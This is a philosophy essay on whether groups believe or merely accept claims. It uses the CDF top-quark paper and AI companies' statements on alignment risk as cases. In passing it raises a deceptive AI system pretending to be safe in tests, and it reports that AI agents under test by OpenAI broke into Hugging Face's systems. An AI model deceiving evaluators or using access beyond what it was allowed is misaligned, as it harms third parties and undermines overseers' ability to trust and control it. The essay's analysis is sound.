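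The word "tacitly" is the weak point. The philosopher Alban Bouvier examined the same episode in 2010, along with the Copenhagen school of quantum mechanics and the Austrian school of economics. He concluded that Gilbert needs to distinguish several kinds of joint commitment for her account to fit real cases, and that groups like these have difficulty meeting even her weak version of the common knowledge condition. He seriously doubted that implicit joint commitments are possible. Whether or not he is right, Grace's colleagues at a table of seven can learn far more from her silent nod than anyone can from the silence of a gastroenterologist who may never have read the panel's statement. Wray seems to be right about most fields most of the time. A better test of group belief is a team whose members must all sign the same text.

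### The evidence for the top quark

The standard model of particle physics includes six quarks, and by the early 1990s experimenters had confirmed all of them except the top quark. The physicists of the Collider Detector at Fermilab, or CDF, were looking for it near Chicago by smashing protons into antiprotons. Because they could not see a top quark directly, they counted collisions that left the kind of debris a pair of top quarks should leave, and compared that number with the background, the number of similar collisions that other processes would produce.

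In 1994, the CDF collaboration published a 61-page paper claiming evidence for the top quark, and a short letter summarizing it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing Staley's history of the episode, puts the collaboration at almost 400 scientists, while Physics World's *The top quark* (2004) says there were about 500. The letter's author list fills more than a page and includes 34 institutional addresses.

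*Evidence for Top Quark Production in p̄p Collisions at √s=1.8 TeV*, a letter by Abe, Albrow and colleagues, reported three searches. One looked for collisions that produced two energetic electrons or muons. The other two looked for a single electron or muon along with at least three jets, which are sprays of particles. Because top quarks decay into bottom quarks, these two searches also tried to identify a jet that came from a bottom quark. One looked for a particle that had decayed a short distance from the collision, and the other looked for an additional "soft" electron or muon, with less momentum than the first.

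| Search | Found | Expected from background | Chance that background alone gives at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two electrons or muons | 2 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Tags from a displaced decay | 6 | 2.3 | 3.2% |
| Tags from a soft electron or muon | 7 | 3.1 | 3.8% |

None of these results is impressive alone. To combine them, the physicists simulated many samples containing only background and found that 0.26 percent of them, or about one in 400, produced 15 or more counts. That probability corresponds to 2.8 standard deviations.

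Members disputed the number 15 because they disagreed about whether to count collisions or tags. Three collisions had both kinds of tag, so the 13 tags came from only ten collisions, and CDF had 12 candidate collisions in all. Counting tags gives extra weight to the three collisions with two tags. The letter defends this by arguing that such a collision is about six times more likely to contain jets from bottom or charm quarks than to be a false alarm.

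They also disagreed about whether to publish several papers or one long one, how far to trust various simulations, how to find displaced decays, and where to set the minimum momentum for a soft electron or muon. Several of these arguments came from a worry about what physicists call tuning on the signal. If experimenters adjust their selection rules after seeing which collisions would pass, they can unintentionally make an ordinary fluctuation look like a discovery. The 0.26 percent figure would then be too low, because the calculation assumes the rules were fixed in advance. The reviewer for Physics World, who had belonged to CDF, says the physicists knew of two valid ways to select their data, and the one they chose turned out to give the stronger signal.

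Another awkward result came from collisions that produced a Z boson and several jets, which the physicists used as a control because top quarks do not decay into Z bosons. They expected 0.64 tagged collisions and found two. With so few collisions, this might have been chance, but it might also have meant that something other than top quarks was producing the tags. The letter lists this result among the features of the data that do not support the top quark hypothesis.

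The optimists wanted to call the paper "Discovery of the Top Quark", and the skeptics wanted "Search for the Top Quark". Particle physicists usually take "search" to mean that the signal is weak or absent, and "observation" or "discovery" to mean that it is beyond reproach. After months of meetings, the collaboration settled on the unusual word "evidence". The letter concludes that the data "give evidence for, but do not firmly establish, the existence of the top quark". The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of William Rehg's *Cogent Science in Context*, which discusses the case, says that the paper "could not go forward until the group was satisfied with its adequacy".

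Like the hiring committee that settled on everyone's second choice, the physicists compromised, but they did so by weakening the claim until more of them could believe it, which brought the group's view closer to its members' opinions. A physicist who thinks that CDF has discovered the top quark must also think that it has evidence for one, so the optimists could believe every word of the conclusion, even if they found it timid. A committee member who prefers another candidate, however, has to disagree with the claim that the compromise candidate is the best.

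Some members still thought the tests were biased and the stated significance misleading. For them, signing the paper may have been closer to acceptance than to belief. De Ridder requires all operative members to trust the procedure, so if these members count as operative, CDF did not believe its own conclusion. That condition seems too strict for a group of 400, in which someone will always distrust some part of the procedure. On Gilbert's account, CDF had a belief about the strength of its evidence but did not yet believe that the top quark exists, however many of its members privately thought so.

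According to Staley, some of the skeptics later reanalyzed the old data with new methods, added new data, and used both to cast doubt on parts of the 1994 result. Whatever the physicists had committed themselves to, it did little to prevent this criticism. In 1995, with more data, CDF published *Observation of Top Quark Production in Pbar-P Collisions*, which reported an excess of 4.8 standard deviations. A second Fermilab collaboration, D-zero, announced an observation at the same time.

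A group view that starts out cautious and becomes firmer as evidence comes in behaves much as a belief should. A rejectionist can reply that CDF's purpose was to report what its data supported, so a premise it accepted for that purpose would have changed in the same way. This seems correct. When a group's goal is to get the answer right, belief and acceptance lead to nearly the same conduct, so a well-run collaboration is a poor place to look for the difference between them.

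### Practical reasons in a group's claim

Staley (2007) argues in *Evidential Collaborations* that practical factors in a decision to issue a group statement can help the group evaluate evidence. For example, a physicist who wants to publish before a rival has a practical reason to answer a skeptic's objection if the skeptic can delay the paper. Staley describes writing the CDF paper as experiment by other means, because members tested one another's assumptions as they argued over drafts, often by analyzing the same data in another way. Lackey's examples of companies, by contrast, give the impression that practical considerations can only corrupt a group's view.

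Staley found that some members had alienated their colleagues and so had trouble getting them to study the methods they proposed. Other members told him that those methods simply did not work. In his view, social pressures influenced which methods the collaboration examined but did not determine whether a method was valid.

Staley also explains how people with conflicting assumptions can agree about evidence. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence, or how strongly the data indicate that a hypothesis is correct, from the security of a claim about that evidence. A claim is secure to the extent that it would still hold if one of the assumptions behind it failed. For example, the CDF physicists estimated most of the background to the displaced-decay tags from their own data, using an assumption that probably made the estimate too high. A simulation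 gave a figure 1.6 times lower, which would have made the signal look better. People who trusted the simulation and people who didn't could agree that the background was no higher than CDF's estimate. In *Evidence and Justification in Groups with Conflicting Background Beliefs* (2010), Staley proposes that a conclusion is ideally justified when there is secure evidence for it.

### Publishing without believing

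Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright would not have blamed the skeptics for signing. In 2021 they argued that scientists may properly publish a conclusion even if it is false and unjustified and they do not believe it. They reject the rule, accepted by many philosophers, that a person should not assert something unless she at least has good reason to believe it. Successful scientists have broken this rule, they say, citing the early work of the physicist William H. Bragg. They also think that science needs looser rules to succeed in the long run. Scientists test one another's conclusions, and one who kept every doubtful idea to herself would deprive her colleagues of ideas worth testing.

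One objection is that readers rely on published conclusions. A doctor who reads that antibiotics cure ulcers will not repeat the trial before prescribing them. If the authors thought the conclusion was probably wrong and did not say so, they have misled her, even if their paper is useful to other researchers.

The objection is strongest for readers outside the field. Particle physicists knew what "evidence" meant in a title, but the philosopher who reviewed Staley's book recalls a newspaper headline that said physicists had "observed" the top quark, and having to read on to learn that they had only detected certain decay products more often than expected without it. Dang and Bright seem right that authors need not believe their conclusion, as long as readers can tell how firmly the authors stand behind it. The CDF letter meets this condition because it reports the awkward Z events and states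 that the case is not settled.

### Whether a team can know what it only accepts

Most people would say that by 1995 CDF knew that the top quark exists. Rejectionism makes this hard to say. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, explain the problem, which can be put as a short argument:

1. To know that p, one must believe that p.
2. Groups have no beliefs.
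3. Therefore, groups know nothing.

Hakli accepts the second premise and rejects the first. He thinks a group's knowledge can rest on acceptance, which needs a different kind of justification from belief. Someone who sees rain through the window can be justified in believing it is raining without having an argument for it. But someone who chooses to accept a proposition must be able to give reasons for that choice. Others can challenge those reasons, and then the reasons for them, so justification has no final stopping point and depends partly on context. Hakli denies that this leads to any strong form of relativism.

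Simion and her colleagues object that Hakli has not shown that groups lack beliefs. As they present his argument, beliefs typically form automatically, whereas groups deliberate. They correctly reply that people deliberate too, for instance when deciding whether to trust a witness. But this does not answer Hakli's objection that groups can adopt views at will, which people cannot do even when they deliberate.

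Their other objection is better. Hakli requires the members, or at least the operative ones, to agree that a proposition is their group's view, but groups seem to know things that nobody has agreed on. Each member of a ship's crew handles one part of the navigation, and together they bring the ship into port. The crew may know the ship's speed and direction even if no single sailor has considered the question. Similarly, a government may know that its budget will run out before the year ends, although its members have never met to accept this.

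A collaboration as large as CDF probably knows many things in this way, with one group understanding the magnet and another the software. Hakli's account fits its published conclusions much better. The members had agreed on every sentence, and they backed the conclusion with 61 pages of reasons that any physicist could challenge. For such conclusions, rejectionists can keep group knowledge if they grant that knowledge does not always require belief. Wray and Rolin already come close to this by defining knowledge as justified true belief or acceptance. Simion and her colleagues prefer to start from knowledge itself and leave open whether groups have beliefs.

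### Committing to methods

Perhaps scientists jointly commit to ways of settling questions rather than to the answers. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2020 that scientists share little more than a rule that they must settle disagreements with detailed data. People can follow such a rule together without agreeing on anything else or having heard of most of the results it produces.

This avoids several of the difficulties with Gilbert's claim about scientific communities. Researchers learn the rule in their training, so a field does not need a conference to adopt it. This also removes Andersen's conflict between standing by a belief and sharing the evidence against it. A physicist who reports that an accepted result is wrong keeps her commitment, and her colleagues are entitled to rebuke her only if she hides or fakes the finding.

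It is less clear whether scientists are jointly committed to their field's conclusions. Gilbert allows people to commit themselves in advance to whatever their leader says, and a method could take the leader's place, so that scientists would be jointly committed to believing whatever their methods produce. But the same methods often produce papers that contradict one another, and nobody thinks that physicists must support both. For a whole field, it seems better to say that the members share a commitment to the methods and hold their own opinions about the results.

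A team that publishes under all its members' names commits them to the wording of the paper as well as to the procedure for agreeing on it. CDF's physicists made both commitments. If one of them had told a reporter in 1994 that CDF had discovered the top quark, without first saying that this was a personal view, the others would have had reason to complain. Anyone who later found an error in the background estimate would have owed it to the same colleagues to tell them.

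## How to tell belief from acceptance in a company's public record

When a company writes "we believe", a reader has to work out who "we" are before asking what they believe. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he thought the company was taking part in a reckless race to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Hubinger then wrote that he "personally" puts the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. "Personally" is the kind of preamble that Gilbert describes, and it marks the estimate as Hubinger's own. The "we" in his earlier statement could mean Anthropic, its alignment researchers, or everyone in the field who shares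 the worry.

Pettigrew explains why such sentences are hard to interpret. People often use the name of one thing for something connected with it, as when they say that Downing Street is holding a press conference and mean the British government. The rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. If workers are digging up the pavement in Downing Street, readers know that the street is meant. But the word "believes" doesn't show who is meant, because the directors, the researchers and the whole staff of a company can all have beliefs. Readers have to rely on what they know about the company and the kind of document they are reading.

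### Who stands behind each kind of document

Research papers are the easiest case. The operative members are the authors, probably the lead authors above all. Outsiders can write to any of them and check any published methods and data. A company may have to approve its employees' papers, but allowing a team to publish a conclusion does not make that conclusion the company's own.

A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, probably has two sets of operative members. The people who ran the tests settle what the results were, and the managers who decide whether to release the model settle what those results mean for its safety. "We" may therefore refer to different people in different chapters. Outsiders can check whether the conclusions follow from the published results, and researchers with access to the model can repeat some of the tests. Finding out which tests the company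 left out is much harder.

Readers know least about who decided on the claims when a company post is unsigned. The executives responsible for the subject probably did, perhaps after lawyers and press officers adjusted the wording, but outsiders cannot see who approved the post or who objected. Readers can still compare the post with earlier ones and with what the company does.

A chief executive's signed essay shows what one operative member is prepared to defend. It establishes the company's view only if the company has given him the power to commit it in this way, as in Gilbert's example of the leader. Readers can compare the essay with his interviews and check whether the company later repeats its claims in its own name. The same applies to essays by other senior figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in one, "Currently I believe that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring"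 well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. This did not make the claim OpenAI's official position, though the company might find it hard to disagree with him.

Some documents are attributed to both a company and named individuals. OpenAI published a blog post calling for an international organization to oversee AI development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* attributes the text first to the company and then to Pachocki and the chief executive, Sam Altman. It seems reasonable to treat such a post as both an official position and a statement by two people who can answer for it.

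### An open letter and two endorsements

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In a copy of the letter with the same title, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later put the number above 1,290.

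These numbers are large, but they are small shares of the companies' staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough calculation based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. By the evening of July 28, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. A simple summativist cannot tell from this whether any of the companies believes what is in the letter, since employees who had not signed may have agreed with it, disagreed or never read it.

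The signatures are better evidence about operative members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several of its other founders, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. But they signed as individuals, and according to a note on the website, the signatories' comments are personal and need not represent any company's views. Like the people who sit on both the dress code committee and the phone committee, they may endorse a view in one capacity without endorsing it in the other.

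On Gilbert's account, the signatories may have formed a group view. Each openly expressed readiness to stand behind the text, and the list of signatories was public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The anonymous signatories fit Gilbert's account less well, because the others could not rebuke them for contradicting the letter without knowing who they were.

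The shared view is also modest. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Mowshowitz considers this clever drafting, because people could sign without agreeing about how great the dangers are. The CDF physicists did something similar when they settled on the word "evidence".

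By the day after publication, OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote "we believe" that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Anthropic wrote that it supported the letter and that its own research on self-improving AI systems pointed to the need for such tools. These statements would have been official positions even if no employee had signed, whereas the signatures of Google's employees do not give Google a position.

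The letter's signatories also write that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Coming from Amodei, this is good evidence about Anthropic, but an engineer who signed may know no more than an attentive outsider about what the directors have settled.

### Five tests

Once we know who is making a claim, we can ask whether they believe it or only accept it. Rejectionists think no evidence could show that a company believes something, but they can still use the tests below to find out whether the company treats its position as a person treats a belief or uses it as a premise for some purpose.

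| Test | Where it comes from | Suggests belief | Suggests acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reason did the company have for adopting the claim? | Townsend's requirement that the members settle whether it is true | Evidence that the claim is true | A benefit of adopting it |
| What happens when the evidence changes and the goals don't? | Brown's point that a belief should fit the world | The claim changes | The claim stays the same |
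| What happens when the goals change and the evidence doesn't? | Wray's argument that groups adopt views as means | The claim stays the same | The claim changes |
| Do regulators, investors and engineers hear the same claim? | Bratman's point that people accept a premise in a context | They do | They don't |
| Does the company state a degree of confidence? | The contrast between graded belief and all-or-nothing acceptance | It does | It gives a flat yes or no |

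Companies choose which reasons to publish, and a board that adopts a claim to please its funders can find data to cite afterwards. Anthropic's endorsement of the open letter cites its research, which is the right kind of reason for belief, while the quoted endorsement from OpenAI gives no evidence. But a short statement can easily leave out an argument that took up a whole meeting. Minutes and internal messages would be better evidence than either endorsement. Giving a practical reason also doesn't rule out belief. A company that says it is assuming a model is dangerous because a mistake would have serious consequences may also believe that the model is dangerous.

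The second and third tests work best when only one thing changes. Ada's team changed its answer as soon as its budget was safe, so the money is the obvious explanation. In real cases, more than one thing usually changes. Suppose a company raises a large sum from investors and soon afterwards stops warning that its safeguards are too weak. It may have wanted the warning only while it was asking for money to fix the problem. But it may also have spent the money on better safeguards, in which case the evidence has changed as well as the incentive.

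A group can merely accept a claim even if it revises the claim to fit the evidence, as the rejectionists could say of CDF, and it may believe a claim it leaves unchanged if the new evidence is weak. Readers have more reason to be suspicious when a company ignores strong results that point one way but promptly announces weak results that point the other way.

Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering provides some evidence for the fourth test. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks to investors, compared with 38 pages in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX. Anthropic warns in the filing that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its own models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate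 safety measures in place. These warnings to investors are similar to what Hubinger told the public.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies have to disclose risks when they sell shares, and they commonly list many, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that lists a risk is saying only that something could happen, and it may think that very unlikely. Many of the warnings are also about the business. For instance, Anthropic writes that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic.

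Differences between audiences are often more informative. The New York legislator Alex Bores complained in his posts that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If a company tells the public that its technology could be catastrophic and tells legislators that the danger is remote, it cannot believe both in the ordinary way. But a company could oppose an audit bill while believing that AI is very dangerous, if it thought the bill would do little about the danger. To apply the test to OpenAI, one would have to read what its lobbyists said about the risks.

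Numbers seem to be strong signs of belief, but so far the clearest ones come from individuals, not from Anthropic itself. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. His estimate does not conflict with Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent", because Hubinger meant the death of everyone, while Amodei also counted severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems. The employees' "real risk" and OpenAI's "may" do not express a degree of confidence, since they fit a 5 percent chance as well as a 60 percent one. A company may avoid numbers just because its operative members cannot agree on one. If Lennertz is right, even an official percentage might be only a premise.

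The second and third tests probably deserve the most weight. It takes a company only a few careful drafts to give a good reason for a claim, add a percentage and use the same wording everywhere. It is harder to keep a convenient claim consistent with the evidence for years, especially when new evidence counts against it.

Checking whether employees keep to the company line would not work as a sixth test, because operative members owe one another support for a jointly accepted premise as much as for a shared belief. Employees may also keep quiet to keep their jobs. Open dissent is no better as evidence, but it helps to know, as with Grace's failed test, whether colleagues answer the dissenter with evidence or only with worries about money.

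### The arithmetic of precaution

A company can have good reason to act as if something were true even when it thinks it's probably false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards for a new model cost 1 unit and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause losses of 20 units. For simplicity, assume the safeguards always work, a harmless model causes no losses, and the company bears all losses itself. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous.

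Safeguards cost the company 1 whatever the model is like. Without them, it should expect to lose 20 × p, so safeguards are worth their cost when 20 × p is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 0.05.

The table also assumes that companies can have beliefs and that, as with the seven researchers, believing something requires a credence of at least 0.75.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Expected loss without safeguards | Cheaper choice | What the company believes |
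|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.6 | No safeguards | The model is not dangerous |
| 0.05 | 1 | Both cost the same | The model is not dangerous |
| 0.15 | 3 | Safeguards | The model is not dangerous |
| 0.50 | 10 | Safeguards | Neither |
| 0.80 | 16 | Safeguards | The model is dangerous |

If the company puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.15, it believes that the model is not dangerous but is right to treat it as dangerous. If it announces, "We are treating this model as dangerous," it has told the truth about its policy. A journalist who reports that the company believes its model is dangerous has made a mistake, and so has a critic who calls the company dishonest when the model turns out to be harmless.

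With the same numbers, the second and third tests can mislead. If new results lower the probability from 0.15 to 0.08, the company has become more confident that the model is harmless, but the safeguards are still worth having and the policy stays the same. An outsider will see no change until the probability falls below 0.05. Suppose instead that the probability stays at 0.15 and a rival's launch makes delay more expensive, so that safeguards cost 4. The expected loss without them is still 3, so the company would save money by dropping them. Its policy would then change because of its goals and not the evidence, as one would expect of an acceptance. Dropping the safeguards is honest if the company explains that the cost has changed, but not if it claims to have discovered that the model is safe.

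Less convenient assumptions raise the threshold. If safeguards prevent only half of the losses, they are worth their cost only when p is above 0.1. If the company would bear only 5 of the 20 units and the public the rest, the company's threshold is 0.2. If p were 0.15, the company would save money by leaving the model unguarded, although the public would be much better off with safeguards.

An outsider who knew the costs in the original example could infer from the company's precautions only that it put the probability at 0.05 or more. The larger the possible loss, the less she could infer. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.0005, and almost anyone who was not certain of the model's safety would take the precaution. So if she knows only that a developer treats human extinction as a serious possibility, she can infer very little about how likely it thinks extinction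 is.

### How a company could know what it believes

A company might be able to settle the question more easily than outsiders can, by reporting its own attitude. Schwengerer (2024), in *Self-Knowledge in Joint Acceptance Accounts*, argues that groups can know their own attitudes, and that this gives their reports some authority. If a party publishes a manifesto, critics may call the party insincere or say its plans will fail, but they would rarely say it is sincerely mistaken about what it intends.

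Groups have less authority about their own states of mind than individuals do, however. It is reasonable to ask a company how it knows that it believes alignment is difficult, though it would be odd to ask someone how she knows that she feels cold. The company can answer by pointing to a discussion, a vote or the experts it relied on. It may also have to reply that it doesn't know yet, perhaps because the people who could settle the matter have not met.

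On Schwengerer's account, a group knows that it believes p if and only if:

1. its operative members jointly accept that the group believes p;
2. they do so because each of them believes that they have jointly accepted p, and this belief leads to the acceptance in a normal way, not by a fluke;
3. the group does believe p.

Schwengerer gives the example of Apple's directors, who have jointly accepted that they want to release a new iPhone. Because they did this openly, each of them knows about it. If someone asks what Apple intends, they can easily agree on an answer, and it will almost certainly be correct. They go wrong if they decide what the company believes or intends on some other basis, such as how the answer will sound. He thinks groups can deceive themselves in this way, by ignoring what they have already accepted.

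A group's knowledge of its own beliefs matters for blame. In the court case over BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an important question was whether the company had been merely negligent or had knowingly ignored the risks. If BP had testified that it did not believe the risks were unusually high, the court would have had to decide how far to trust a company's account of its own beliefs. Schwengerer argues that groups have little excuse for failing to examine their beliefs, because they can easily find out what they believe.

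His argument assumes that a group's joint acceptance of a proposition is its belief, which rejectionists deny. The directors of an AI company may all know that they agreed to say alignment is difficult and still not know whether the company believes it or has only adopted it as a premise. On de Ridder's account, this is even harder to find out, because a director who privately distrusted the procedure may never have said so.

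Schwengerer describes another method, in which a group learns about itself by discussing what it would do in imagined situations. Microsoft's directors, for example, could find out whether the company wants to expand by asking which competitors they would buy if they could. He thinks this is too slow to explain the authority of everyday statements, but it is well suited to telling belief from acceptance. The directors of an AI company could ask one another whether they would still call alignment difficult if saying so no longer helped them recruit researchers or influence regulation, and which results would make them stop. They would be applying the second and third tests to themselves, and they could also ask one another about their private doubts.

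## Official claims about how hard alignment is

Anthropic's fullest early statement on how hard alignment might be is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an unsigned post dated March 8, 2023. Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe could prove anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided this range into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
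- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large and focused research effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people, or choose its values, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic said it believed "a wide range of scenarios are plausible" but gave no probabilities. It said that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should "always act under the assumption" that it might be in such a scenario, or close to one, until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

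The premise Anthropic accepted in this instruction was only that the pessimistic scenario was possible. Anthropic can't have meant to assume that the scenario was true, because in that scenario nobody should develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic was working toward it. Anyone who finds the pessimistic scenario plausible already believes the premise, but the instruction adds a rule about when to stop relying on it. An Anthropic researcher who becomes convinced that alignment is easy must go on planning for the possibility that it isn't, much as the person in Bratman's example doesn't rely on the ladder before checking it. So Anthropic both believed that it was uncertain and accepted a premise for planning, and it would hold the premise without the belief only if it grew more optimistic.

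Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its uncertainty and its caution. It was uncertain because the behavior of even near-future AI systems is hard to predict, which is a reason to doubt any confident forecast. It favored caution because "getting it wrong" could be disastrous, which is a reason to act carefully whichever scenario is true.

It is less obvious what evidence would change the company's view. If Anthropic's research went well, its models would eventually pass even very hard safety tests. The company said that this could mean a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic, since a deceptive system might only be pretending to be safe. Anthropic also named research that might tell the two apart, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing internally. That gives it a reply to the objection that no test result could count against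 pessimism. Saying what would change its mind is a sign that a company believes its stated view, but it would deserve little credit for saying so if it never did the research.

Anthropic's research budget would be weak evidence of which scenario it thought most likely. It aimed mainly at intermediate scenarios because safety research would probably make the most difference there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gave the optimistic scenario a probability of 60 percent, the intermediate one 30 percent and the pessimistic one 10 percent. Suppose also that research designed for each scenario would do 1, 10 and 2 units of good, respectively, if that scenario held. The expected benefits would be 0.6, 3 and 0.2 units, so Anthropic would be right to work mostly on the intermediate scenario even though it thought the optimistic one twice as likely.

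Anthropic's wording gives a small clue about whose views these are. On the speed of AI progress, it wrote that "many of us" had long believed one thing and that "most of us" had become increasingly convinced of another. Pettigrew would presumably approve, since readers can see that these are members' opinions. On the three scenarios, Anthropic wrote "we believe". The writers reported their colleagues' opinions separately elsewhere, so they probably meant this as a claim for the company to stand behind.

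Gilbert's account fits such a claim well. A founder who gave the pessimistic scenario a 5 percent chance and another who gave it 60 percent could both let "plausible" stand as the company's view, just as CDF's optimists and skeptics could both sign a paper that claimed "evidence". A summativist could also say that Anthropic believed it, though Lackey would ask whether the founders' reasons were coherent together.

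A rejectionist can point out that Anthropic needed the difficulty of alignment to be uncertain, because a company that trains powerful models for the sake of safety research makes most sense if the question is open. The company itself said that the stakes of its work are much lower in the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, it must not build the systems it was founded to study. This is a good reason for suspicion, but people who sincerely thought the question was open might have founded the same company. It would help to know whether Anthropic's leaders ever wrote down what evidence would count as "sufficient", and whether they did so before they had results to judge.

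### OpenAI's four-year goal

Four months later, on July 5, 2023, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*, by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment. The post announced a team that would work out how to make superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than humans, follow human intent.

Sutskever and Leike's goal was to solve the core technical problems of alignment within four years. OpenAI would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to this work. A goal is neither a belief nor an acceptance. They called theirs "incredibly ambitious" and said that they might not succeed, so missing the deadline would not show that they had believed anything false.

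They also said they were optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem. They cited promising preliminary experiments, increasingly useful ways to measure progress, and the chance to study many of the problems in existing models, all of which bear on whether the problem is solvable. But the post was also a job advertisement. Near the end, Sutskever and Leike told machine learning experts that the problem was tractable and that they could make enormous contributions to it. Wray would point out that optimism could help the team hire these experts whether or not it was justified.

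The firmest claim in the post was pessimistic. Sutskever and Leike argued that OpenAI's existing techniques relied on people to supervise AI systems, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They concluded that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence," without writing "we believe" or giving a degree of confidence. They would have had no reason to argue from the limits of human abilities unless the question was whether the claim was true. This points to belief, although the flat wording might suggest acceptance.

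In a footnote to "Introducing Superalignment", OpenAI explained that it was very uncertain how fast AI would develop and so would "choose to aim for the more difficult target". This is a working assumption, stated openly. Like Bratman's planner, who budgets for the top of each cost range, OpenAI prepared for superintelligence without predicting when it would come.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. On Gilbert's account, two departures do not cancel a joint commitment. OpenAI's remaining leaders may have agreed in a meeting to give up the commitment, or they may just have stopped talking about the deadline. Gilbert's alliance of states changed its view through argument, and her account is harder to apply when people just stop mentioning a view.

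In the post's favor, Sutskever and Leike let outsiders judge their success. According to another footnote, solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it has been solved. They would have had little reason to set that standard if they had wanted the claim only for recruitment. But OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left, not because a result had shown that alignment was easier or harder than they thought, and one would expect a company to do this if the claim were a premise it no longer needed.

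OpenAI's records of computing use could help show whether the company accepted the premise that alignment needed a large research effort. If the team received its promised share of computing until it closed, the company at least planned on that premise. If it did not, even the rejectionist reading, that the company accepted the premise without believing it, may credit the company with too much, because it may only have announced the premise.

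### A changed view of deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) sets no deadline. OpenAI presents it as a snapshot of its current thinking and reports a change of mind. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single leap, so it treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, which is why it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one.

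OpenAI's view that AI progress is gradual could well be a belief that followed the evidence, since AI models did become useful step by step. But over the same years OpenAI also became a company that sells access to its models, which made the view very convenient. Because the evidence and the company's interests changed together, neither of the two most reliable tests gives a clear answer. Records of what OpenAI's leaders said to one another before they released ChatGPT would be more useful. If they already thought progress would be gradual, they held the view before ChatGPT's success made it so profitable.

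OpenAI was more guarded about alignment itself. It said it was cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that ordinary training will produce well-behaved systems without special effort. OpenAI's leaders could agree not to rely on this premise while disagreeing about whether it is true. OpenAI also believed that people could use more intelligent AI to help align superintelligence, but added that this was "not yet proven" and that new evidence might change its approach.

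Sutskever and Leike's plan had rested on much the same hope, since they wanted to build an automated researcher that would do most of the alignment research. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded soon after their announcement, describes this researcher as a roughly human-level system that would then solve the remaining problems. So OpenAI had lost the team and dropped the timetable but kept the central idea. A view that outlasts its best-known advocates at a company looks like the company's own, which favors Gilbert. A rejectionist can answer that OpenAI also kept the idea because it lets a company treat building more capable models as part of the solution.

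### Safety cases and a shelved model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this and other incidents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. Industries such as aviation already use them. OpenAI wrote that it believed a "new era" had begun in which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards.

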